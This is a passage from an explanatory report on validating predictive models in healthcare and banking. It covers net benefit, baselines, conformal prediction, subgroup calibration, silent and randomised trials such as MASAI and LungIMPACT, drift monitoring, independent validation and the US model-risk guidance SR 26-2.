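A threshold of 10% therefore means that treating a healthy person does one ninth as much harm as treating a sick person does good. Net benefit counts the true positives (TP) and subtracts the false positives (FP) at that exchange rate:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{TP}}{n} - \frac{\text{FP}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For the screening model this gives $0.016 - 0.098/9$, or about 0.005, which is equivalent to finding five cases in every 1,000 people without treating anyone who is healthy.

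| Strategy at $t$ = 10% | Sick people treated | Healthy people treated | Accuracy | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 16 | 98 | 89.8% | 0.005 |
| Treat everyone | 20 | 980 | 2% | −0.089 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 98% | 0 |

The model is slightly the best of the three options. Following its alarms beats treating no one when their positive predictive value is above $t$, and here 14% is only a little above 10%. It beats treating everyone when the risk among unflagged people, here 4 in 886 or 0.45%, is below $t$. These particular alarms are therefore useful for thresholds between 0.45% and 14%. For a treatment with serious side effects and a threshold of 20%, following them would be worse than treating no one.

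ADNEX shows why the comparison with treating everyone matters. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44. This is far higher than 0.005 largely because nearly half of these women had cancer. Giving all of them advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The gain of 0.014 over treating everyone is equivalent to sparing 13 women in every 100 unnecessary advanced surgery without missing any more cancers, so a model can be worth using despite poor calibration.

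Miscalibration can also make a model harmful. Suppose a model predicts twice everyone's real risk, and a clinic uses it to treat anyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. The clinic will then treat people whose real risk is 7%. A 10% threshold implies that treating nine people unnecessarily does as much harm as treating one person who needs it does good. Out of 100 people at 7% risk, seven benefit, but the harm to the other 93 equals the benefit to about ten.

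The threshold has to come from the medical decision. Testers sometimes choose the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, which assumes that a missed case and a false alarm matter equally once the frequency of the condition is taken into account. This is almost never true in medicine. Clinicians also disagree about the right threshold. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave values from 5%, which means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations per cancer, to 40%, which means accepting up to 1.5. A decision curve plots net benefit across such a range, and ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both simple strategies throughout it.

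The published version of this guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends that every study report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the condition. However, net benefit is only a calculation, and it assumes that doctors will act on every alarm and ignore everyone else.

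### Simple baselines

A validation should report a baseline for every measurement. For a model that guides treatment, the baselines are treating everyone and treating no one. An $R^2$ or error rate is hard to interpret without a simple method's score on the same test cases. Useful baselines include a constant prediction, a linear model with the same inputs, and whatever tool people already use.

For example, biologists can raise or lower the activity of one gene in a cell (a perturbation) and measure how thousands of other genes respond. Doing this for every gene and every pair of genes would be far too expensive, so several teams have built deep-learning models to predict the responses. Some are foundation models, which are first trained on measurements of millions of single cells.

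Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep models. In one experiment, the models learned from 100 single-gene perturbations and 62 pairs, then predicted the responses to 62 other pairs. All seven had substantially larger errors than a baseline that added the two genes' individual effects and used no data on pairs. No model was better at finding pairs whose joint effect differs from this sum than a baseline that predicted the perturbations would change nothing.

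For perturbations of single genes that were missing from the training data, no deep model consistently beat a linear model, or even a baseline that always predicted the average training response. The only approach that consistently did better was a linear model pretrained on perturbations in a different cell type. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers of the deep models to check the code, which makes it less likely that the models were run badly. The study used only four data sets, all from cancer cells.

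Some of the comparisons in the developers' own papers were too easy to win. In the paper on scGPT, one of the foundation models, the linear model appears to have been set up so that it predicted no change for any unseen gene.

The choice of metric can also hide poor generalisation. Most genes barely respond to a weak perturbation, so a model that predicts the cell's normal state will closely match the measured gene activity but miss the effect researchers care about. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* found this pattern across three kinds of prediction task. *Diversity by Design* (2025) warns that metrics which reward uninformative averages can lead laboratories to choose poor models.

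Later results have been mixed, but more favourable to foundation models. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, tested more than 600 models. They also saw no clear benefit on the single-gene perturbations in the small gene-pair data set that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used. Some models were much better than the baselines on a larger collection with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell types. In two of those cell types, a model that combined many sources of information matched the estimated limit set by experimental error. Drug responses were harder to predict, and no method convincingly beat the baselines at predicting their size.

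The best single source of information in that study was a network of known gene interactions, and its predictor averaged the responses of the most similar genes. More elaborate predictors did no better. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, reached a compatible result with eight methods on six data sets. Six of the eight methods appear below.

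| Method | Correlation between predicted and measured changes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, using databases of gene function | 0.548 | 0.127 |
| Random forest, using features from a foundation model | 0.519 | 0.118 |
| Average training response | 0.489 | 0.124 |
| Linear (bilinear) model | 0.477 | 0.143 |
| GEARS, a neural network that also uses gene function | 0.452 | 0.165 |
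| LPM, a neural network | 0.267 | 0.251 |

The training average beat both neural networks and the linear model. Panagopoulos and colleagues ran every method at its default settings, which probably favours random forests because they need little tuning. Together, the evidence suggests that good information about genes helps a lot and that complicated ways of using it have so far added less. *The Delta Gap* (November 2026) again found that a simple linear baseline beat every deep variant it tested on one widely used data set.

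Panagopoulos and colleagues also found that one common measure was flawed. It is the share of the genes predicted to change most that really are among the most changed. When they lengthened the list from 50 genes to as many as 4,000, the winning method changed in 86.7% of comparisons. The evaluation software copies each prediction once for every measured cell, then runs a significance test as if the copies were independent. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, this multiplies the test statistic by 7.6. Even a baseline that always predicts the average untreated cell produced apparently significant changes in 69% of cases.

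Established risk scores are the natural baseline in medicine. Surgeons estimate the risk of death after a heart operation with EuroSCORE II, a logistic regression. Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026), in *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, review attempts to replace such scores with machine learning. The comparison they consider most instructive covered more than 220,000 patients. Random forests and boosted trees had an AUC of about 0.83, against about 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, and were no better calibrated. A decision curve suggested some gain in net benefit, but the team that ran the comparison judged the clinical effect modest.

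Magouliotis and colleagues think the gain is small because these models use a short list of measurements chosen by experts, and a regression already captures most of the information in them. They expect larger gains from images and continuous recordings. Some published gains also come from comparison with a weak model. For example, EuroSCORE II is known to underestimate deaths after surgery for a torn aorta, so outperforming it there proves little when a score designed for that operation exists. Their paper is a narrative review of hand-picked studies, so it can't establish how large the typical gain is.

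### The uncertainty of a single prediction

An average error doesn't show which predictions to trust. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) attributes the success of one group of gene models to test responses that resemble training responses. It proposes using the distance between a predicted response and its nearest training response as a confidence score.

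Conformal prediction goes further and attaches a margin with a guarantee. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version, which works as follows for 90% coverage:

1. Fit the model on part of the data.
2. Use it to predict 99 other cases, the calibration cases, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, $\hat{q}$.
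4. For each new case, report the interval from $\hat{f}(x) - \hat{q}$ to $\hat{f}(x) + \hat{q}$, where $\hat{f}(x)$ is the prediction.

If a model predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for six days and $\hat{q}$ is 2.5 days, the interval runs from 3.5 to 8.5 days. For $n$ calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, $\hat{q}$ is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest error, where the brackets mean rounding up. For $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th smallest.

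The new case's error and the 99 others make 100 errors. If the new case is no different in kind from the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest and therefore within the margin. This holds for any model, though a bad model gets wide intervals. The method needs at least nine calibration cases for 90% coverage and at least 19 for 95%. With fewer, the interval is infinite.

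A conformal interval describes one outcome, whereas a confidence interval for an error rate describes the model's average performance. The 90% coverage of a conformal interval is an average over new cases and over possible sets of calibration cases. With one set of 99 calibration cases, the real coverage is typically within about three percentage points of 90%, and with 999 it is typically within about one.

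The guarantee requires exchangeable data, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. I.i.d. cases always meet this condition. Patients from a different hospital or a later year may not, and then the intervals can cover far fewer than 90% of outcomes without any obvious warning. If only the mix of inputs has changed, and testers know how it changed, they can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones.

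### Subgroups

Conformal prediction also doesn't guarantee 90% coverage in every subgroup. Suppose the intervals contain the true outcome 95% of the time in a subgroup with 80% of the patients, and 70% of the time in a subgroup with the other 20%. Overall coverage is still 90%. The gap between subgroups can be larger for yes-or-no outcomes. In the screening example, a procedure that always predicted "healthy" would be right for 98% of people but for none of the 20 who have the condition.

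The usual fix is to calibrate each group separately, using its own calibration cases to set its own margin. Testers can do the same for sick and healthy people. This works for a limited number of chosen groups. With continuous inputs, no method can guarantee coverage for every combination of input values without further assumptions, unless its intervals are too wide to be useful.

Good overall calibration can also hide errors in subgroups. If a model gives everybody a risk of 10%, and the real risk is 5% in one half of the population and 15% in the other, its overall calibration is perfect. A clinic with a treatment threshold between 5% and 15% would make the wrong decision for one half. In *Beyond AUC*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2026) cite PREDICT, a breast cancer model that was miscalibrated for young women whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes and who had received no systemic drug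 treatment. They also cite colorectal cancer models that ranked people acceptably but needed recalibration for each country. When a model does worse on new patients, they recommend comparing subgroups to find where it fails.

A validation should therefore report calibration, net benefit and the AUC for each important subgroup, along with the number of events in it, which often limits how precise the estimates can be. In the screening example, the sensitivity of 80% comes from only 20 people with the condition, and its 95% interval runs from 56% to 94%. If the model caught all ten of the women who had the condition and six of the ten men, the interval for the men alone would run from 26% to 88%. That result can't show that the model performs poorly for men, but it is a good reason to collect more cases among them before anyone relies on the overall figure.

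## What should be tested before and after a model is put to use?

The measurements in the last section can all come from stored records, but those records can't show whether a model will receive the same data when it runs live, how staff will respond to it, or whether anyone will be better off. Where mistakes have serious consequences, testing should therefore happen in stages.

| Stage | What it adds to the stage before |
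|---|---|
| Frozen model with a written protocol and pass mark | A standard that nobody can adjust after seeing the results |
| Retrospective external test | Accuracy on past cases from other places or later periods |
| Silent trial | Accuracy on live data, with their gaps, delays and changes of format |
| Limited use with human review | How people respond to the output, and how much work it makes |
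| Randomised comparison | Whether outcomes are better than without the model |
| Monitoring | Whether the earlier results still hold months or years later |

### A frozen model and a pass mark

Freezing a model means fixing the exact version under test, including its alert threshold and the code that prepares its inputs. The protocol specifies the cases, the outcome, the measurements and the result that will count as a pass. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how teams at Duke Health work with clinicians to set targets relative to current practice before they build a model. They judge the finished model on accuracy and on workload, such as alerts per shift.

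In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which used one fixed version of Transpara. This deep-learning system scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. The team set two pass marks in advance. After 80,000 women had enrolled, screening with AI support had to detect more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. At the end of the trial, the AI-supported group could have at most 20% more interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and found before the next round, than the group screened with standard double reading.

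The first pass mark, a limit for stopping the trial early, was lenient. Standard screening found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women, and the AI-supported group could have found two-fifths fewer and still passed. The AI-supported group actually found 6.1 per 1,000.

Retrospective tests of the same software version had found that the 10% of mammograms with a score of 10 contained 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening detects. In the trial, two radiologists therefore read the mammograms that scored 10 and one read the rest. But past records could not show how seeing a score would affect a radiologist's reading.

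### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases but nobody who could act on its output sees it. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a neural network that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUC was 0.90. In a silent trial at their hospital from August to December 2020, with 523 kidney examinations from 150 patients, its AUC was 0.50 and it classified every kidney as obstructed.

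The team first suspected the patients' age, since the new patients were 35 weeks old on average instead of 61. But adding age and the side of the kidney to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The cause was the file format. The original images had been saved as JPEGs, which discard some fine detail, while the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to about 0.85.

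The team had already used those cases to find the fault, so that figure is not an independent test result. They added the cases to the training data and ran a second silent trial on 711 examinations from 202 new patients, where the AUC was 0.91 to 0.92. Only 28 of these patients had an obstruction, so the estimate is less precise than one would expect from 711 examinations.

Smaller drops are probably more typical. In *DEPLOYR*'s silent trials of 12 random forests that predict laboratory results, the AUC was generally several points lower than on past records. One likely cause was that some data in the hospital's archive were not yet available when the models made live predictions. The paper recommends using the silent trial to make the final decision on whether to launch.

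A silent trial can also help to choose a model's settings. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes software that looks for 124 kinds of abnormality. Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester ran it silently on 13,802 consecutive X-rays to decide which findings should move a patient up the queue. With the chosen settings, the software caught 96% of lung cancers in a separate set of past patients. Those cancers were all visible on the X-ray, so the share will be lower in practice.

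*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for running them. Most of the trials reported AUCs and similar scores, but far fewer compared the model's outputs with what clinicians found at the time.

### Limited use with human review

At the next stage, a small group of users sees the predictions, and a person makes every decision. The testers record how often people overrule the model, whether they were right to do so, and how long the checking takes.

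Data of this kind come from LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of software that reads chest X-rays in the English health service. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, report that the software and the radiology report disagreed on 30% of 93,326 X-rays. Expert reviewers rechecked 26,505 of these disagreements and recommended further action in 4,994, or 19%. The paper's summary gives 6,750, which appears to include 1,756 cases that nobody reviewed. People who work with the software said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly.

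Some of the overruled warnings were right. Among people later diagnosed with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the software had flagged but radiology had reported as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days for people whose X-rays both had found abnormal.

### Two randomised trials

A randomised comparison measures outcomes with and without the model in groups that differ only by chance. In MASAI, after each woman's mammogram was taken, software assigned it to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

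| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed. The trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, but AI support did cut the radiologists' readings by 44%.

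AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so the higher sensitivity should be interpreted cautiously. The next screening round would probably have found some of the other extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. All the mammograms came from one make of machine, and 16 radiologists at one centre read them, so the results may differ elsewhere.

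The LungIMPACT trial shows that good accuracy may not lead to better outcomes. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* reports that the software had high sensitivity and specificity in earlier tests. In the trial, it flagged 503 of the 558 people who were later diagnosed with lung cancer. Five hospital trusts switched its priority alerts on or off at random by day and used the same version of the software throughout. On days with alerts, abnormal X-rays went to the front of the queue.

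| Median time from X-ray to | Alerts on | Alerts off |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Diagnosis of lung cancer | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The alerts saved 13 hours, but diagnosis takes more than six weeks, so even if none of the saved time had been lost later, patients would have been diagnosed only about 1% sooner. The delays were in the steps after the report, where scanners and appointments were scarce. In a smaller study by some of the same researchers, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis was 32 days, compared with 63 under routine reporting, though that study included only 49 cancers.

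Radiologists could see the software's findings on all days, so LungIMPACT tested only the alerts. It doesn't show whether reading X-rays with the software is better than reading them without it.

### When a useful warning looks like a false alarm

Once people act on a model's predictions, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. Suppose a model flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 45 of the other 900 would deteriorate. Doctors treat every flagged patient and nobody else.

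| | No treatment | Treatment halves the risk | Treatment always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Alerts that appear to be right | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The model and the patients are the same in every column. The model appears less accurate as the treatment becomes more effective, and with a perfect treatment it scores below chance. A silent trial is often the last opportunity to measure accuracy without this problem.

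Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they are meant to predict. The data then depend on the model. If $D(\theta)$ is the population that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, the model's performative risk is

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

where $z$ is a case with its inputs and outcome. In the ordinary true risk, by contrast, the population is fixed.

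The usual response to falling accuracy is to retrain the model on recent data, which can make matters worse. Suppose doctors treat patients whose predicted risk of deteriorating is at least 30%. The first version of the model predicts a 40% risk for a group of patients, so doctors treat them and 20% deteriorate. A version retrained on those outcomes predicts 20% for similar patients, so they go untreated and 40% deteriorate. The next version predicts 40% again. Each version fits its training data but wrongly predicts the outcomes that follow its use.

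Retraining can also settle on a stable prediction. Suppose instead that doctors give more care to patients with higher scores, so that the real risk is 40% minus half the predicted risk. Successive versions then predict 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, approaching 26.7%, where the prediction matches the outcome and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, and they prove that retraining leads to one under certain conditions. But 26.7% is the risk with the usual care, and a doctor who mistook it for the risk without care would undertreat these patients.

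A stable model does not always have the lowest performative risk, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) explains the difference. In the example, with squared loss, predicting 32.5% gives the lowest performative risk, although only 23.8% of patients would then deteriorate. The exaggerated prediction leads to more care, which makes deterioration rarer and easier to predict. A model can therefore achieve low error on live data by changing the outcomes as well as by predicting them.

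### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that used random forests, boosted trees and similar methods to predict which pupils would finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared its predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with their actual outcomes. About 97% of the pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, as did 83% of those labelled moderate risk and under 70% of those labelled high risk. The AUC was 0.80.

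They argue that a high-risk label should lead schools to help the pupils who get it, so that more of them graduate and the prediction proves wrong more often. To measure this effect, they compared pupils just above and just below the cut-off between the moderate and high labels. These pupils are almost alike, but only those below the cut-off get the high-risk label. Among 1,888 pupils very close to the cut-off, the label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 12, so the system may have helped or may have done nothing.

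The system's developers originally estimated an AUC of 0.86. Successful help for flagged pupils would lower the AUC, but so would ordinary changes over time, and the AUC alone can't separate the two effects. The scores were also far too pessimistic. Roughly 80% of White pupils with a score of about 35% graduated. Even the top of the interval, 12 points, is much too small to explain that gap, so most of it was probably miscalibration.

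Schools had little guidance on what to do with a warning. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded what they did, so it is impossible to tell whether the help failed or was never given. Perdomo and colleagues also found that using only data about schools and districts could direct help just as well as individual scores, because pupils in the same school had similar chances of dropping out. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools would also be easier to act on.

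### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Wisconsin's system also shows how late outcomes can arrive. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on data from pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, because later classes had not yet reached graduation. If the link between inputs and outcomes had changed in 2017, nobody could have seen it in the graduation data for years.

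Some outcomes are never observed. A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so if its model wrongly rejects a certain group, the lender can't detect the mistake from its loan records. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would reject. If a lender approves 200 of 10,000 such applicants and 15% of them default, it knows the default rate for the whole group to within about 5 points. The drawback is some extra bad loans. A hospital could similarly withhold alerts for a few randomly chosen patients, but this is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts help.

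### Monitoring for drift

Drift is distribution shift that develops while a model is in use. When outcomes are late or missing, the people running the model can still track several things:

- the share of missing values in each input, and each input's average and spread
- the distribution of predicted risks and the share of cases flagged
- how long predictions take to arrive
- how often users overrule or ignore the model

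Checks on a model's inputs and predictions would have caught the kidney model's failure within days, because it classified every case as obstructed. They can miss a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes if the inputs still look normal. An alarm also doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, since the mix of patients may have changed. Kwong and colleagues suggest checking for changes in how staff record the data, in who the patients are and in clinical practice.

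Alarm limits have to allow for chance variation. Suppose a model normally flags 10% of the 500 patients it assesses each week. The weekly share then has a standard error of 1.3 points, so limits set three standard errors from the normal share run from about 6% to 14%. If the model is stable, the share falls outside these limits about once in 370 weeks. A team that checks 50 quantities every week should expect about seven false alarms a year with these limits, and nearly 120 with limits of two standard errors.

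Wide limits are slow to detect small changes. If the true share rose from 10% to 12%, the weekly figure would take about 12 weeks on average to cross the limit. A cumulative-sum chart, which adds up successive small deviations, would detect the rise in about five weeks with the same rate of false alarms.

Banks often use the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each of several score bands now ($a_i$) with the share when the model was built ($e_i$):

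$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

A common rule is to investigate when the population stability index, which measures how far the distribution of new cases has shifted from the original, exceeds 0.1. With ten bands and 10,000 original cases, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.02 for 500 new cases but 0.18 for 50. A branch with only 50 new cases a month would therefore exceed the limit in most months even if nothing had changed, so the limit should depend on the number of cases.

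Once outcomes are known, the most useful check is often to compare the number of events with the number predicted. This check is slow if events are rare. If the model predicts 20 events a month, any monthly count from about 11 to 29 is consistent with chance.

### Retesting an updated model

When a model is updated, its earlier test results apply only in part to the new version. Only 9% of the 390 studies of clinical models reviewed in *AI/ML Model Updating for Patient Safety in Healthcare* mentioned any plan for updates.

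If a team tests every update on the same cases, the results gradually become a less reliable guide to performance on new ones. The simplest protection is to test each version on a new batch of cases and then add that batch to the training data, as Kwong and colleagues did. A team can also keep a locked test set and reveal only whether an update passed, which limits how closely developers can fit the model to that set. Contest organisers may hide small improvements on a leaderboard for the same reason.

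The new version can run beside the old one on the same cases, without its predictions being used. This takes fewer cases than testing each version on a separate set. If the two versions make the same number of errors on 2,000 cases, and exactly one of them is right on 4% of those cases, the team can be 95% confident that the new version's error rate is at most 0.7 percentage points higher than the old one's.

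However, people are still acting on the old version during this comparison, which biases the result. In the hospital example, suppose the old version flags 100 patients and the update flags none of them. According to the records, the update would avoid 80 false alarms and miss 20 real cases. But if treatment had protected 20 of the 80 patients counted as false alarms, the update would miss 40 real cases. A team should therefore look closely at cases that the old version flags and the new one doesn't, and withhold alerts at random where that is acceptable. If the update changes how many alerts staff see, it also needs another period of limited use.

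### How strong is the evidence for testing in stages?

No source discussed here compares organisations that followed the whole sequence with those that skipped parts of it. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, recommend a similar sequence, but their paper is a narrative review and so amounts to expert advice. The best support comes from cases where a later stage exposed a problem that an earlier one missed, as in the silent kidney trial and LungIMPACT. These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes research on models after development as "methodologically heterogeneous", so advice on monitoring rests on weaker evidence than advice on randomised trials.

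*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a finding that AI medical devices approved in the United States without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled as validated ones. Companies that skip validation may be less careful in other ways too, so the missing tests may not be the cause of the extra recalls.

Most AI medical devices on the market have not been through the later stages of testing. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. They found trials through links in the regulator's summaries, so they will have missed some. None of the trials they found was run solely in one country outside the United States, so their count leaves out MASAI, which ran only in Sweden.

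The main objection to the full sequence is that it is slow and expensive. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a version of a model may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. The MASAI trial took nearly five years to evaluate a single version of its software, from enrolling the first woman in April 2021 to publishing the main result in January 2026.

How much it matters that a trial tested an older version of the model depends on what the trial found. LungIMPACT's result should largely carry over to newer versions, because better accuracy wouldn't shorten the wait for a scan. MASAI's result depends more on how well the software ranks mammograms, so a new version should at least match the old one on fresh cases before anyone relies on the trial. Low-risk tools can reasonably skip the randomised trial, especially if mistakes are easy to notice and reverse.

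Trials can also be easier to run than the objection implies. LungIMPACT randomised days instead of patients, took its data from routine records and did not need individual consent, and only one person opted out. A hospital could run such a scheme permanently while the software changes. At LungIMPACT's rate of about 32 lung cancers a month across five trusts, there would be too few cases to judge each monthly update separately, but the hospital could judge the policy of always using the latest version, which is the choice it faces.

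## Who should do the checking, and what do regulators ask for?

The people who build a model usually run most of its tests, and their results tend to be favourable even when nobody cheats. They make choices such as which period to use, how to define the outcome, which cases to exclude and which simple method to compare against. They often make these choices after seeing some results, and they search harder for mistakes when a score is disappointing. Suppose a team could defend any of five test designs, and each would estimate a true AUC of 0.75 with a standard error of 0.02. If the five estimates were independent, the highest would average about 0.77. Such choices may be one reason why all six Epic models had lower AUCs in outside studies than the vendor had reported.

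### What independence requires

Independent validators are people who did not build the model and whose pay does not depend on its launch. Using separate staff is not enough if they work from the developers' prepared data, because an input that records the outcome will give both teams the same inflated score. Validators need to rebuild at least a sample of the test set from raw records and check when each field is filled in.

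The validators should also keep the outcomes of the test cases hidden from the developers. The developers hand over a frozen model, the validators score it, and both sides record the attempt. Suppose a model passes if it gets at most 5% of 1,000 hidden cases wrong. A model with a true error rate of 6% has about a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the developers can submit five equally poor versions, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 41%, though it will usually be lower because similar versions make similar mistakes. The log of attempts shows how many tries a pass took.

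Finally, validators need the power to stop a launch or limit the model's use. American bank regulators call this arrangement "effective challenge". According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the challengers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes.

A drawback of independent validation is that outsiders know less about the data. A validator new to a hospital may not know that its doctors order a lactate test only when they suspect infection. Developers should explain such practices, but they shouldn't choose the test cases.

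### Models whose code and data the buyer cannot see

Many banks and hospitals buy their models, and the seller often keeps the code and training data secret. The buyer can still measure accuracy by running the model on its own cases.

Testing a vendor's model on the buyer's past cases can give misleading results. A vendor that trains on records pooled from many lenders may already have used the buyer's own borrowers, and the buyer can't tell from outside. Cases that began after the vendor froze the model avoid this problem, but if the outcome is default within 12 months, the first results from them arrive more than a year after the freeze. Until then, the buyer has to rely on the vendor's description of its training data, so the contract should require one. The contract should also require notice of every new version and time to run it beside the old one.

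The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators accept that a bank might not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but say the principles of model risk management still apply. Under their guidance, banks should learn what they can about the model's design, development data and performance, have someone inside or outside the bank validate it, and keep checking its predictions against outcomes. The guidance doesn't cover what a bank should do if the vendor refuses to answer.

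That refusal is a real possibility. Regulators have complained that the firms that run banks' core systems sometimes give the banks little transparency (Campbell, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, 2026). In September 2026 four federal agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk, and comments are due by 16 December (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). Under the proposal, banks would remain liable for what their providers do in regulated activities, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026).

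A single organization could also check each vendor on behalf of many buyers. The *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), a July 2026 draft plan, would create a voluntary body to set standards for bank vendors and certify them, because many banks now review the same providers separately. The law firm Clark Hill expects the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to provide the initial funding, and expects the plan's terms to change. A certifier might see code and data that no small bank could demand. However, it couldn't certify that a model is accurate for a particular bank's customers, so each bank would still need its own test.

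### The American banking guidance

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced guidance that had shaped model testing at banks since 2011. The old guidance is known as SR 11-7 and the new as SR 26-2, after the Federal Reserve's letter numbers.

SR 26-2 applies to complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. How much checking a model needs depends on its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity, its assumptions and the weaknesses of its data. Materiality combines how much business depends on the output with what the output is for. A bank might only list an immaterial model and watch its performance, but it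 should look much more closely at a model that sets capital or approves mortgages.

Validation has three components:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators review the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. For some models, evaluating the theory is less practical than using interpretability measures or comparing the model with another one.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare predictions with what happened, for example by back-testing.
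- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change.

The agencies give out-of-sample and out-of-time testing as examples of tests developers may run, but they set no sample size, metric, splitting method or pass mark. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it if the bank limits its use or monitors it more closely.

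The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the new guidance with the old.

| | Earlier guidance (SR 11-7) | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with more than $30 billion |
| Effective challenge depends on | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing |
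| Independence of validators | Detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and authority to challenge developers | Quality depends on the rigour of the review, not on organisational structure |
| Tests described in detail | Included back-testing of trading-loss estimates, checks of computer code and analysis of cases where staff overrode the model | None |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Excluded |

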